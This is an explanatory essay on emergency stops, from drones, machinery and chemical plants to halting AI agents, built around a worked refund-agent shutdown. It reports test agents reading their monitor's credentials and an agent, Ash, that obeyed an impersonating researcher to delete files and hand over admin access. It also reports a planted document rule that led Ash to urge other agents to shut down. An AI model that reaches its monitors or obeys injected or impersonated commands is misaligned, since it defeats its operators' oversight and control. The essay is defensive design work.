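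Designers could make a drone halt whenever it loses contact, but an enemy could then stop it by jamming its signal. A stop command has a similar weakness, because an enemy who learns to imitate it could disable every drone of that type at once. The 2012 version of the department's directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of weapon failures. The 2023 version requires protection against tampering and interference, in proportion to what could go wrong.

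Encryption and authentication make a stop command harder to forge, but they don't help if jamming keeps it from arriving. A better answer is to build the stop into the weapon. Before launch, the commander sets how long and where it may search. When time runs out or it reaches the boundary, the weapon ends its mission, even if no one can contact it. The directive's limits on time and area work this way. If the link is down, the weapon can't get further input from an operator, so it can only end the engagement.

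Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses contact with 20 minutes of its permitted time remaining. It could travel another 33 kilometres in a straight line. If the commander has also confined it to a square five kilometres across, it must stay over ground that someone has already judged acceptable. But the boundary works only if the drone can determine its position, which an enemy can disrupt by jamming or faking satellite signals. A simple timer is more dependable because it needs no signal and can still end the mission if navigation fails.

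Militaries have used this idea for more than a century. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines permits drifting contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control. Under the 2012 directive, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft could still engage targets if communications failed, but only those that an authorised person had already selected.

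These limits restrict where and for how long a weapon can do harm, but they don't prevent it from picking the wrong target. A drone that mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle can strike it in the first minute, inside its permitted area. Testing, restrictions on the kinds of target it may attack, and the commander's choice of location have to address that risk. A half-hour search over open sea carries far less risk to civilians than the same search over a town.

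Another objection is that people are too slow for missile defence. A missile flying at 700 metres a second that first appears 25 kilometres away arrives in about 36 seconds. If a dozen arrive together, nobody can assess each one. The directive therefore allows supervised defences to fire automatically. People decide beforehand whether to turn on the automatic mode and what it may engage, and they may also be able to halt it between attacks.

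The military objections are therefore strong against a stop that depends on a radio link or a fast human response, and much weaker against automatic limits. The Board's phrase "human or automated" would have made that distinction plain. In its absence, the main American texts compare as follows on the points that decide whether a stop works:

| Text | What it asks for | How fast | Who or what stops the system | On what evidence | How tested |
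|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and Playbook (voluntary) | Ways to bypass, disengage or deactivate a system, and people assigned to use them | Organisations should measure response times; no target | Whoever the organisation assigns | Thresholds that the organisation sets | Regular safety evaluation; no drill of the stop itself |
| Generative AI Profile (voluntary) | Criteria for deactivation, with escalation and communication plans | Timelines for repairs, none for the stop | The organisation's own risk authority | Criteria that the organisation writes | Left to the organisation |
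| Governable principle (2020) | The ability to disengage or deactivate | Not stated | Not stated | "Unintended behavior" | Left to other principles and policies |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Engagements that end at set limits, and clear procedures for deactivation | For supervised weapons, before unacceptable damage | Trained operators or the weapon itself | Limits on time, area and other conditions | Realistic trials against adaptive enemies; no pass mark for stopping |
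| NSPM-11 (2026) | Controllable systems that no vendor can disable without federal approval | No public figure | The government, not a vendor acting alone | Outcomes that people monitor | Rigorous testing throughout; methods left to agencies |

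## How are emergency stops built into machines and plants?

None of these American texts limits how many seconds a stop may take or how often it may fail. Engineers who build machines and chemical plants calculate both. Their work on stopping machines goes back to factories where one waterwheel or steam engine drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. According to *Myth busting* (Nix, 2011), machine builders realised then that workers needed a quick way to stop a machine when something went wrong.

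### The red button

The modern emergency stop is a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard known as ISO 13850, sets out how it must work. A single human action must trigger the stop. The button must work at all times and override every other function of the machine, without interfering with other protection such as fire suppression. After someone presses it, no start command may take effect until a person deliberately resets it.

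Resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine. The person who releases the button may be unable to see a colleague still clearing a jam on the far side, so restarting has to be a separate decision.

ISO also requires that nobody should have to think about the consequences before pressing the button. The designer has to consider them in advance and make sure that stopping creates no new hazard. On some machines, for example, the magnet that holds the workpiece may have to stay on after everything else has stopped. A clerk at the refund shop who wonders whether the button will leave customers half paid will hesitate, and that is the designer's fault.

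An emergency stop button must latch when pressed and physically force its electrical contacts open. An icon on a touchscreen doesn't qualify, according to an engineer in Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*. The phone messages that Summer Yue sent to her inbox agent were even further from an emergency stop, since the agent could ignore them.

ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that can't replace guards and other safeguards. It does nothing until a person notices the danger, and people sometimes fail to press a button right beside them.

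### Three ways to halt a machine

Pressing the button doesn't always cut the power at once. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), the electrical standard for machines that engineers call IEC 60204-1, recognises three categories of stop, which Control Design illustrates:

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately and the machine coasts to rest | Someone pulls the plug |
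| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | A motor slows a heavy drum before disconnecting |
| 2 | The machine stops but keeps its power | A production line pauses between batches |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a category 2 stop leaves power available and the machine could start again without further human action.

A category 0 stop cuts a machine's power immediately, but a heavy flywheel can keep spinning dangerously for a long time afterward. A motor that still has power can brake it much sooner. The American machinery standard nevertheless allowed only category 0 emergency stops until a revision in 2002, according to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*.

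One machine can use all three stop categories. On the robot arms described in Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, the red button triggers a category 1 stop. If a person walks through a light beam around the robot, the arm makes a category 2 stop and holds its position under power. If the arm detects a fault or exceeds a safety limit, it makes a category 0 or 1 stop.

The refund shop has similar choices. It can revoke the payment key at once, let the agent finish a payment in progress and then revoke the key, or pause the agent and leave the key valid. The last option is convenient for routine maintenance but a poor choice for an agent that has started misbehaving.

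### How far away should a guard stand?

Many machines also stop without anyone pressing a button. A light curtain, for instance, is a row of beams across the opening of a machine. When a person breaks a beam, the machine halts, but this protects them only if the machine has stopped before they reach it. Engineers therefore calculate how far from the danger the curtain must stand:

S = KT + C

S is the distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time the machine takes to stop after the beam breaks, and C is a supplement for how far a hand can reach past the beams before they detect it. At a walking speed of 1,600 millimetres a second and a stopping time of half a second, the person covers 800 millimetres, so the curtain must stand 800 millimetres plus C away. Better brakes that halved the stopping time would let the factory move the curtain 400 millimetres closer.

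The current edition of the standard, ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024), splits the supplement in two. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula as S = KT + D + Z, where D (written D<sub>DS</sub> in the standard) covers reaching past the guard and Z covers factors such as measurement error and worn brakes. A reaching hand moves faster than a walking body, so K rises to 2,000 millimetres a second for guards close to the danger. Engineers who measure the stopping time must use the longest of ten measurements. If the machine moves, they also add the distance it could travel towards the person before it stops.

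These distances don't protect everyone, because ISO excludes people who run, jump or fall towards the machine. Someone running at four metres a second would cover two metres in that half-second and reach the moving parts well before the machine stopped.

The distance gives the stop time to work. The refund shop's one-hour hold on payments does the same job.

### Plants that need a set order

An abrupt halt can release heat and pressure, so a chemical plant has to shut down in a set order. For a reactor that gives off heat, the order might be to close the feed valves, keep cooling water flowing until the reaction subsides, and only then stop the pumps.

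Most large plants have a safety instrumented system that triggers emergency stops automatically. A sensor measures something such as pressure, a logic unit compares the reading with a limit, and a valve closes if the reading passes that limit. The international standard for these systems in the process industries is IEC 61511. Perez places this layer of protection after the operator's response to an alarm and before relief valves and physical containment, so that each layer can catch what the others miss.

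Engineers commonly build the system so that losing power or signal also puts the plant in its safe state, though IEC 61511 doesn't require this. For example, a spring might close a fuel valve unless compressed air holds it open. If the air supply fails or somebody cuts the cable, the valve closes.

This approach works well when safety means shutting something off. Some plants instead need emergency cooling or an injection of a chemical that slows the reaction, and these need power. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, then counts the power supply as part of the safety system and may expect a backup. HSE also wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the ordinary controls, which means considering shared wiring routes and shared maintenance staff. After a shutdown, the system shouldn't normally reset itself.

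Automatic shutdown still depends on a sensor measuring the right thing. Before a toxic gas release killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms had warned of high pressure. The alarms could have had two quite different causes, and the staff assumed the harmless one, a familiar problem with condensation, as Perez recounts.

### Stopping one train among many

Stopping a train can endanger the one behind it. Signals normally let only one train at a time into each stretch of line, but when a train breaks down, the next may get too little warning. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules therefore required the rear guard of a stalled train to go back along the track for at least three-quarters of a mile, clipping small explosive charges to the rail at set distances. The charges went off when a wheel passed over them.

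A driver who heard one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no other signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Perez highlights this rule because it made a breakdown in communication mean "stop". Railways later replaced the guard's walk with radio and a wire that crews clip across the two rails. The wire makes the signalling system register the track as occupied, so the signals behind the train change to danger automatically.

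Pulling the passenger alarm does not always stop a train. On current London carriages, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This makes sense in a tunnel fire, but passengers may not know that the alarm works this way. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, so about thirteen people climbed out onto the track. Nobody had told them that the alarm was working as designed.

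A halted train also has to stay halted. In July 2013 a crew parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions, and the air pressure slowly leaked away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people. The parked train had not been in a safe state, because it relied on an engine that somebody might reasonably switch off.

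### How often does a stop fail?

An emergency stop is rarely used, so it can break without anyone noticing. A valve might seize in March and nobody would know until the plant needed it in October. Engineers estimate how often such faults occur, then test the stop at regular intervals to find them.

If an emergency stop develops hidden failures at a rate of λ per hour and technicians test it every τ hours, the average chance that it fails when needed is about λτ/2. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses this formula. It divides by 2 because a failure can happen at any time between tests, so on average the stop has been broken for half the interval when a test reveals the failure.

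If an emergency stop has one hidden failure per million hours, or one in about 114 years, and is tested yearly (every 8,760 hours), its average chance of failing on demand is 0.0044. If the same stop is tested every five years, the chance is 0.022, five times as high. IEC 61511, as quoted in Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, requires operators to calculate the test interval.

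Frequent tests help less when they cover only part of the stop. In an illustrative example from HSE, a plant halts only once every four years. If technicians test its shutdown valve only then, the valve's average chance of failure is 0.032. If they also move the valve part of the way every three months, the chance falls to 0.015. These partial tests can reveal sticking but not a failure to close fully, so even hourly ones couldn't bring the chance below 0.014. The refund shop would have the same problem if its drills revoked the payment key but never checked whether payments already in the queue also stopped.

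Adding a second valve seems an obvious improvement, since either valve can then stop the flow. If one valve fails with probability p, Groot (2025), in *Simplified PFD formulae for complex architectures*, approximates the chance that both fail as

(4/3)p² + βp.

The first term covers independent failures. It is a little larger than p² because both valves are most likely to be broken just before a test. The second term covers failures that affect both valves at once, and β is the share of hidden failures of this kind. Two valves may come from the same faulty batch or corrode in the same salty air, or one technician may set both wrongly.

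The table shows the formulas' results for the same equipment, with the safety integrity level (SIL) of each. SILs are bands for the chance of failure on demand, each ten times stricter than the one before. SIL 1 runs from 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 to 0.001, SIL 3 to 0.0001 and SIL 4 to 0.00001.

| Arrangement | Average chance of failing | Roughly | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, tested every five years | 0.022 | 1 in 46 | SIL 1 |
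| One channel, tested yearly | 0.0044 | 1 in 230 | SIL 2 |
| Two channels, tested yearly, 12% of failures shared | 0.00055 | 1 in 1,800 | SIL 3 |
| Two channels, tested yearly, 5% shared | 0.00024 | 1 in 4,100 | SIL 3 |
| Two channels, tested yearly, none shared | 0.000026 | 1 in 39,000 | SIL 4 |

With 5% of failures shared, the pair is nearly ten times more likely to fail than if the channels were independent. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared failures, so a third identical valve would add very little protection. Making the second valve a different type, with its own power supply and maintenance crew, would help more.

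The 12% figure comes from *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), which reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggested a shared fraction of 12% for shutdown valves, where an earlier industry handbook had assumed 5%. Values for other equipment ranged from 11% to 20%. The number of shared failures varied greatly between installations, so 12% is only a rough average, but engineers appear to have been too optimistic about backups.

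Engineers can't claim a SIL on this arithmetic alone, because the standards also restrict how they design the equipment, write its software and maintain it. A stop that depends on an operator also can't be more reliable than that operator. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best. If a typical operator has to press the stop in the second row of the table, the whole arrangement fails slightly more than one time in ten, just short of SIL 1.

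### Watchdogs and dead-man's switches

A watchdog timer also applies the old railway rule that a missing signal means danger. It is a counter that a program must keep resetting, perhaps ten times a second. If the program freezes, the counter runs out, and separate circuitry restarts the computer or puts the machine into its safe state.

A watchdog can't tell whether a program is doing the right thing. When Knight Capital's router malfunctioned, it made about 1,500 trades a second and would probably have reset a watchdog on time all morning. Restarting a program also doesn't always stop the harm, since a faulty refund agent may resume paying after a watchdog restarts it.

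A dead-man's switch monitors the operator. Many train drivers must keep a pedal or handle pressed, and the brakes come on if they let go. The switch fails if the driver collapses without releasing it. In 2003, seven people died when a train derailed near Waterfall, Australia. The official inquiry concluded that the driver had suffered a heart attack and that the weight of his legs had held the pedal down.

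Robot makers use a switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position. A frightened person may let go or squeeze hard, so either action stops the robot. According to Universal Robots, the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard requires this kind of switch.

The protection from both devices depends on who has to send the signal. If an AI agent sends it, the signal shows only that the agent is still running. If a clerk must renew the agent's refund permission every half hour, refunds stop when the clerk falls asleep. But a clerk who renews it out of habit, without looking at the refunds, provides little protection.

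### An attack on the stop itself

In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez recounts that it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The affected controllers had entered a fail-safe state and halted the process. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute it linked to the malware, though no court has ruled on who was responsible.

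If the attackers had avoided that mistake, the plant could have gone on running normally with no working automatic shutdown, and its staff might not have found out until they needed one. The formulas for random failure don't cover such a case, because an attacker, unlike corrosion, can time the failure for a dangerous moment. Someone who can reprogram one controller can probably also reprogram an identical backup.

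A mechanical relief valve would still open, because it responds to pressure and has no software to reprogram. HSE recommends this sort of variety and prefers simple devices to complex ones. Machine standards are also beginning to treat security as part of safety. According to Universal Robots, the 2025 robot standard is the first of its kind to require a security assessment, and manufacturers must address any cyber threat that could put people at risk.

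The danger can also come from the AI system itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's own test agents read the credentials of the security tool monitoring them. Anyone building a stop for a capable agent should therefore assume that the agent might reach it, either deliberately or while pursuing another task.

### What AI can borrow

An emergency stop cuts a machine's power without relying on the computer that controls it. An AI agent needs access to accounts, tools and networks as a machine needs power, so its emergency stop should cut that access. Engineers can also copy the rule that someone must restart a stopped machine in a separate, deliberate step. Software often restarts itself after an error, which is helpful when a website crashes but dangerous when an agent is misusing a payment account. OpenAI could have used such a rule in July, when it resumed its tests before anyone understood what the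 agents had been doing.

The reliability figures are harder to apply to AI systems. The formula λτ/2 describes parts that break at random and work again after a test and repair. A software fault may be present from the first day and affect every copy, and passing a test in January is little evidence that the software will handle an input that first appears in June. The formula also assumes that real emergencies are much rarer than tests. If the refund agent hits its spending limit every week, a broken limit will probably cause an actual failure before the yearly test can detect it. Developers can still test the whole chain and look for shared causes of failure, but a claim that an AI system's stop meets SIL 3 would need better evidence than this calculation.

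ISO can also publish a walking speed because people walk at much the same speed everywhere. There is no such figure for AI agents, because how fast an agent can do damage depends on its permissions and may change with the next version of the model. The shop can set its own limit by capping the agent's payments at, say, $18 a second, but the agent may still be able to do other kinds of damage.

Machines also have a known location and a fairly small number of safe states. An engineer can show where a press begins and ends and which buttons stop which parts. An AI agent may have work under way on several companies' computers, without a common system, like railway signalling, to hold back the other tasks when one stops. Perez thinks older stops were manageable largely because each was developed for one concrete technology in a single field, whereas AI spreads across many. A general-purpose agent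 might handle refunds and also adjust a factory's heating, and a halt that is harmless in the first job could ruin equipment in the second.

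## How can a running AI agent be stopped?

An AI agent depends on an agent program, permission to use tools, credentials, a network, a model, a rented cloud account and the chips in a data centre. People can cut it off at any of these levels. Feldgoise and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), point out that each level has its own owner, meaning whoever has the technical control to make the cut.

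### From the agent program to the chip

The table applies this idea to the refund agent, which may have started sub-agents (other agents that do part of its work). The times are rough and apply only if the person in control is awake and has already prepared the cut.

| Level | Who controls it | How fast | What it leaves running | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | The shop, or a vendor that runs the program for it | Seconds | Sub-agents, waiting payments, valid credentials | Only this agent's work |
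| Tool permissions | The shop | From the next request | Actions already under way, other tools | One ability, such as paying |
| Credentials | The shop and whoever issued them | Seconds, or not until they expire | Jobs that other companies have accepted | Any program that shares the credential |
| Network connections | The shop's IT staff or hosting company | Milliseconds if automatic | Work on the cut-off machine, and work already sent out | Everything else on that connection |
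| Model provider's service | The company that runs the model | Minutes, once someone reaches it | The agent program and its scheduled jobs | Other products on the same account or model |
| Cloud account | The shop's administrator or the cloud company | Minutes | Copies elsewhere, waiting payments | Perhaps the shop's whole website |
| Data centre | Its operator | Seconds to cut the power, longer to agree on it | Copies in other data centres | Every other customer there |
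| Chip | Its operator or, in some proposals, a government | About a minute | Copies on other chips | Other work on the same chip |

A stop button in the agent program may not stop the work the agent has started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes tests of Crewroom, an agent program that Joshi built. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command, the program immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command still ran to the end and did its work in all three trials.

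Popular frameworks for building agents have similar faults. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six of them, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all six, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the framework had reported it cancelled.

Cutting an agent's network access can be very fast. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware design, which watches agents from outside the computer they run on, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. That would keep a refund agent from sending anything new, but it wouldn't recall payment requests already sent.

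When a model provider cuts off access to a model, it can affect far more people than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A shop can avoid a similar problem at the cloud level by running its agent and its website under separate accounts, so that shutting off the agent's account doesn't take down the website.

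Stopping an agent at the data centre or chip suits emergencies much larger than a refund fraud. Nitzberg suggests to Hall that each chip could have a dead-man's switch, which would stop it working unless a message came from the authorities every minute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips as ways to restrict AI work at data centres. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, objects that kill switches would raise costs for American chipmakers and make customers fear that Washington could shut down their computers.

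Feldgoise and colleagues recommend finding the least disruptive cut, or combination of cuts, that will halt the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only need to block that person's access. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader cuts and much more coordination. Responders need to know where the incident comes from, who controls the right cut, how to contact them and how to check that the cut worked. A company that waits until an emergency to look up these contacts will lose much of the time it has to respond.

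### How hard to intervene

The shop also has to decide how severe the intervention should be. If refunds reach twice their normal rate, the agent program could throttle the agent to ten refunds an hour and alert a clerk. At four times the normal rate, it could pause the agent. If the agent requests a credential it doesn't need, the program could isolate it by cutting off its tools and network while keeping it in memory for engineers to examine. Staff would terminate it after saving what they needed, or immediately if isolation failed.

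A false alarm does little harm when the first response is mild, so the shop can set a sensitive threshold. But throttling limits the number of refunds, not their size, so a limit of ten an hour gives poor protection if one of them is for $50,000. The shop should immediately isolate an agent that is collecting credentials, because it is dangerous even when throttled.

In May 2026, AI companies, government institutes and researchers met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. The resulting consensus, with contributors from 13 countries, includes ten principles for managing agents. One is interruptibility, which means people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent can't tamper with the mechanisms for doing so.

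Under this principle, a stop should work outside the agent's reasoning. Summer Yue's messages to her inbox agent did not, because the model had to read and obey them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent named Ash that couldn't enforce even its own decision to stop. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but its software kept passing it new messages and it kept answering them.

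Under the Singapore principle, developers build these controls and the organisation using the agent sets the thresholds. Whoever controls the environment the agent acts in is responsible for reversing its effects, which may be that organisation, the platform provider or both. For refunds, the shop knows which payments were wrong and the payment company may be able to reverse them, so both are needed. Their contract should specify who starts the process, because otherwise each may wait for the other.

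Taken literally, "reverse" and "at any point" are too much to ask of an agent that can make irrevocable payments.

### Shutting down the refund agent, step by step

Suppose the refund agent has started three sub-agents, and each pays one wrong $150 refund every minute. Another 40 wrong $150 refunds are waiting at the payment company, which sends one every five seconds. The agents share an access token, a temporary key to the payment account, that is valid for another hour. At 9 p.m. the night clerk notices the trouble and kills the main program.

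The sub-agents keep running, because they are separate processes and one of them is on another company's server. By the time the token expires at 10 p.m., they have paid 180 more refunds, worth $27,000. The payment company has already accepted the 40 waiting payments, so these don't need an agent or a token. They all go out by 9:04, which brings the loss after the "stop" to $33,000. The loss could be larger, because many hosting services automatically restart a program that ends unexpectedly, and the restarted agent could renew the token.

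Revoking the token would have been a better first move. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that revoking one credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents, whether or not the agents cooperate. But revocation wouldn't affect the 40 waiting payments. Some services also accept a token until it expires, without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked.

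Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how all the usual signs of a halt can mislead. In their example, a controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes its token and sees the process exit. A queue has already accepted a message from the task, however, so a worker on another machine can still complete the action. They propose cutting off authority first, then blocking the places where actions take effect, and then accounting for everything in between. For the shop, that means:

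1. **Freeze the agents' authority.** One command from the clerk revokes the token, prevents anyone from issuing or renewing another, and turns off automatic restarts and scheduled jobs. Otherwise the agents could obtain new keys while staff were cancelling the old ones.
2. **Block the payment account.** The payment company holds the queue and refuses the agents' new requests, even if they come with a valid token. If the agents can also email customers, the shop blocks that too.
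3. **Halt all four agents.** Staff suspend the main program, the three sub-agents and anything they have started, save the contents of their memory, and then end them.
4. **Account for every payment.** Staff mark each one as sent, held or unknown.

Suppose the block takes effect one minute after the command. By then, the payment company has processed 12 of the 40 payments. Ten have reached customers, two are unconfirmed, and the other 28 are on hold, along with any requests the sub-agents added in that minute. The shop has lost at most $1,800 instead of $33,000.

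Halting the agents can wait until the third step because they can no longer spend anything. Halting them first would destroy some of the best evidence of what they had started. In a small set of simulated runs, Zhu and Wang found that late actions still went through when the controller only cancelled the task or only cut its authority. The late actions failed when the controller also blocked the destination.

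One of the sub-agents might also answer delivery questions for the shop's other website. Zhu and Wang would let that work continue if it has a separate permission that does not derive from the refund agent's. Customers who have nothing to do with the fraud would still get answers, but only if the shop kept the two permissions apart from the start.

The shop should save the agents' instructions and conversations, the model version, the messages between agents, a list of credentials and the payment company's records. It should keep copies where the agents can't write. The most useful record is a log of what the agents did, and Joshi recommends logging each action before carrying it out. Every payment then leaves a trace, even if someone kills the program halfway through. An action with no recorded result is labeled "outcome unknown, check before repeating", which fits the two unconfirmed refunds.

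Staff can't confirm the halt just by seeing no activity on a screen, because two queues can both look empty while a message is in transit between them. Zhu and Wang therefore allow three verdicts: halted, not halted and indeterminate. The verdict on the third sub-agent stays indeterminate for as long as the other company's server doesn't answer. The shop then has to get an answer from the company or make a broader cut.

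Before restarting the agent, the shop should find out why it paid the wrong refunds and test the repair against the wording that caused the error. The shop should also confirm what happened to each of the 40 payments, give the agent new credentials with narrower permissions, and check for leftover jobs. A named person should approve the restart, and a clerk might approve each refund for the first few days.

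Resuming from the saved state is risky. Khan found that in LangGraph and its JavaScript version, a run resumed after an approval pause repeats the interrupted step from the beginning. If that step had issued a refund before pausing, the customer gets the refund twice. Giving the repaired agent a fresh list of open cases is safer.

### Who can give the command?

Anyone standing beside a machine may press its emergency stop, but operators of an agent on the internet have to restrict who can stop it, because otherwise strangers anywhere in the world could.

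Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers try to break a group of AI agents over two weeks. One researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash detected that the account number hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no memory of the earlier exchange. There, Ash accepted the researcher as its owner and complied with requests to shut down, delete its files and give someone else administrative access.

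The shutdown was probably the least harmful of these. A needless halt wastes some of the owner's time, while the change of administrator could leave the agent taking orders from the attacker. The owner could still have stopped Ash through the virtual machine it ran on, regardless of whom Ash believed. In another test, a researcher planted a rule in a shared document that led Ash to email other agents and try to get them to shut down.

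Both attacks worked because a model had to judge who was speaking. A stop command should go to the agent program or to something outside it, which checks a login or digital signature without relying on the model. The command should also identify the system it applies to and carry a unique number, so that nobody can reuse a recorded copy. At the shop, any staff member on duty might be allowed to stop the agent, while restarting it or changing its administrators would require two named people.

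Strict checks can also keep the right person out. If the clerk has to use the same login service as the agent, a failure or break-in there could prevent the clerk from stopping the agent. The shop could keep a backup in the office, such as a physical security key that can be used only to stop the agent.

### Approval before the irreversible

Large, irrevocable payments need approval beforehand because no stop can catch them, while the stop handles small refunds, which are too numerous for clerks to check. An approval step has to hold back every action that depends on the answer, and many approval steps don't. Suppose a model asks to refund $600 and, at the same time, to email the customer that the money is on its way. The agent program pauses the refund for approval but sends the email. If the clerk rejects the refund, the customer has already been told it is coming. Of the six frameworks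 Khan examined, five ask for approval before an action, and all five had this kind of leak. Even an instant rejection comes too late, because the second action happens in the same step as the pause.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Real models running on LangGraph caused the leak in 215 of 1,200 runs, but Khan had written the tasks so that it could occur. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time and the leak did not appear. Malicious text in the agent's input could reliably trigger it, which is a good reason to fix it anyway.

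Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every action must pass through. It holds actions during a pause, drops rejected ones, and blocks duplicates and anything that arrives after a cancellation. It stopped every violation Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. The gate offers no protection if the agent can bypass it, for example with a second payment key.

A proper stop also withdraws every open approval request. Joshi warns that a request may otherwise stay on the screen after a stop, and that clicking "Allow" can then start the action.

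### Drills, and what developers disclose

People can learn how well a stop works only by using it. Joshi suggests stopping the program before it contacts the model, while the model is answering, while an approval request is open, during an action, and while the program is waiting to retry. Some of these tests need repeating about thirty times, because faults that depend on timing appear only in some runs. One of Joshi's own stop tests failed once in ten runs, and nobody found out why.

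The time to halt should be measured up to the agent's last effect, even if the program reports stopping sooner. In Joshi's 30-second test, the reported time was almost zero, but the actual time was about half a minute. The shop could measure its agent's time to halt by having it pay one-cent refunds to a test account during a drill and noting when the last refund arrives. Even twenty successful drills in a row would be consistent with a stop that fails one time in seven.

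*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a different kind of test. Researchers have an agent check a server's health, order it to halt after its first or second command, and count how many more commands it issues. This is a useful measure of whether a model obeys, but a good result can't replace a drill of the stop mechanism itself, which has to work even when the model doesn't obey.

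Drills also test whether people respond and phone numbers work. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that AI developers set clear rules for escalating an alarm and practise them regularly. A night drill at the shop should include a real call to the payment company, so the clerk learns whether anyone answers and whether that person is allowed to hold the queue.

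Customers have little public information about how to stop AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers had published about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, so a shop that wanted to stop its refund agent might also have had to stop the agent handling delivery enquiries.

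The index relies on public documents and letters from developers, not on tests of the agents. Some of the four may therefore have an undocumented stop, and some of the twenty may have one that works no better than Crewroom's. Some of these products have probably changed since. A buyer should ask for the measured time to halt and find out what keeps running afterwards.

### Can a kill switch contain an AI incident?

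*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) rejects the kill switch in favour of containment. ABI Research's *License to Kill* cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence that revoking access is not enough on its own. These criticisms are right about a switch that takes only one action. Killing the main refund program left $33,000 at risk, and revoking its token would not have stopped the waiting payments.

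But these are reasons to build a better stop, and much of what the critics call containment would be part of a better stop. For example, cutting an agent's network connection both contains it and ends what it is doing to others. Containment prepared in advance can also fail, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and a company that relied on it alone would then have no other safeguard. A sensible company would confine the agent so that it can do little damage, and keep a tested stop for when the confinement fails.

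The objection is strongest for an AI system that has spread to computers nobody has identified. Michael Vermeer of RAND tells Hall that defenders can isolate a system as long as they know where it is running. If they don't know, a cut at any one level may miss the system. Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Accidents of the first kind call for automatic circuit breakers. The second kind would require investing beforehand in reducing what an AI system could attack, since no stop would work once the incident had begun. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

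## Can a person react in time?

The refund shop's shutdown plan starts with a night clerk noticing the trouble and giving a command. This may be the plan's least reliable step. People often don't use a working stop control even when it is within reach, and slow reflexes are only a small part of the reason.

### Twenty minutes beside a stop button

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His clothing caught in the moving steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about a dozen people walked past before somebody called 911, roughly 18 minutes after he fell. Perez recounts that two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator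 at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

Few machines are easier to stop than this escalator. The danger was visible, the button was close by, and anyone may press it, as the transit agency points out in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. Nobody knows why the riders didn't. They may not have understood what was happening, assumed that someone else had called for help, or never noticed the button, and faster reflexes would not have helped in any of these cases.

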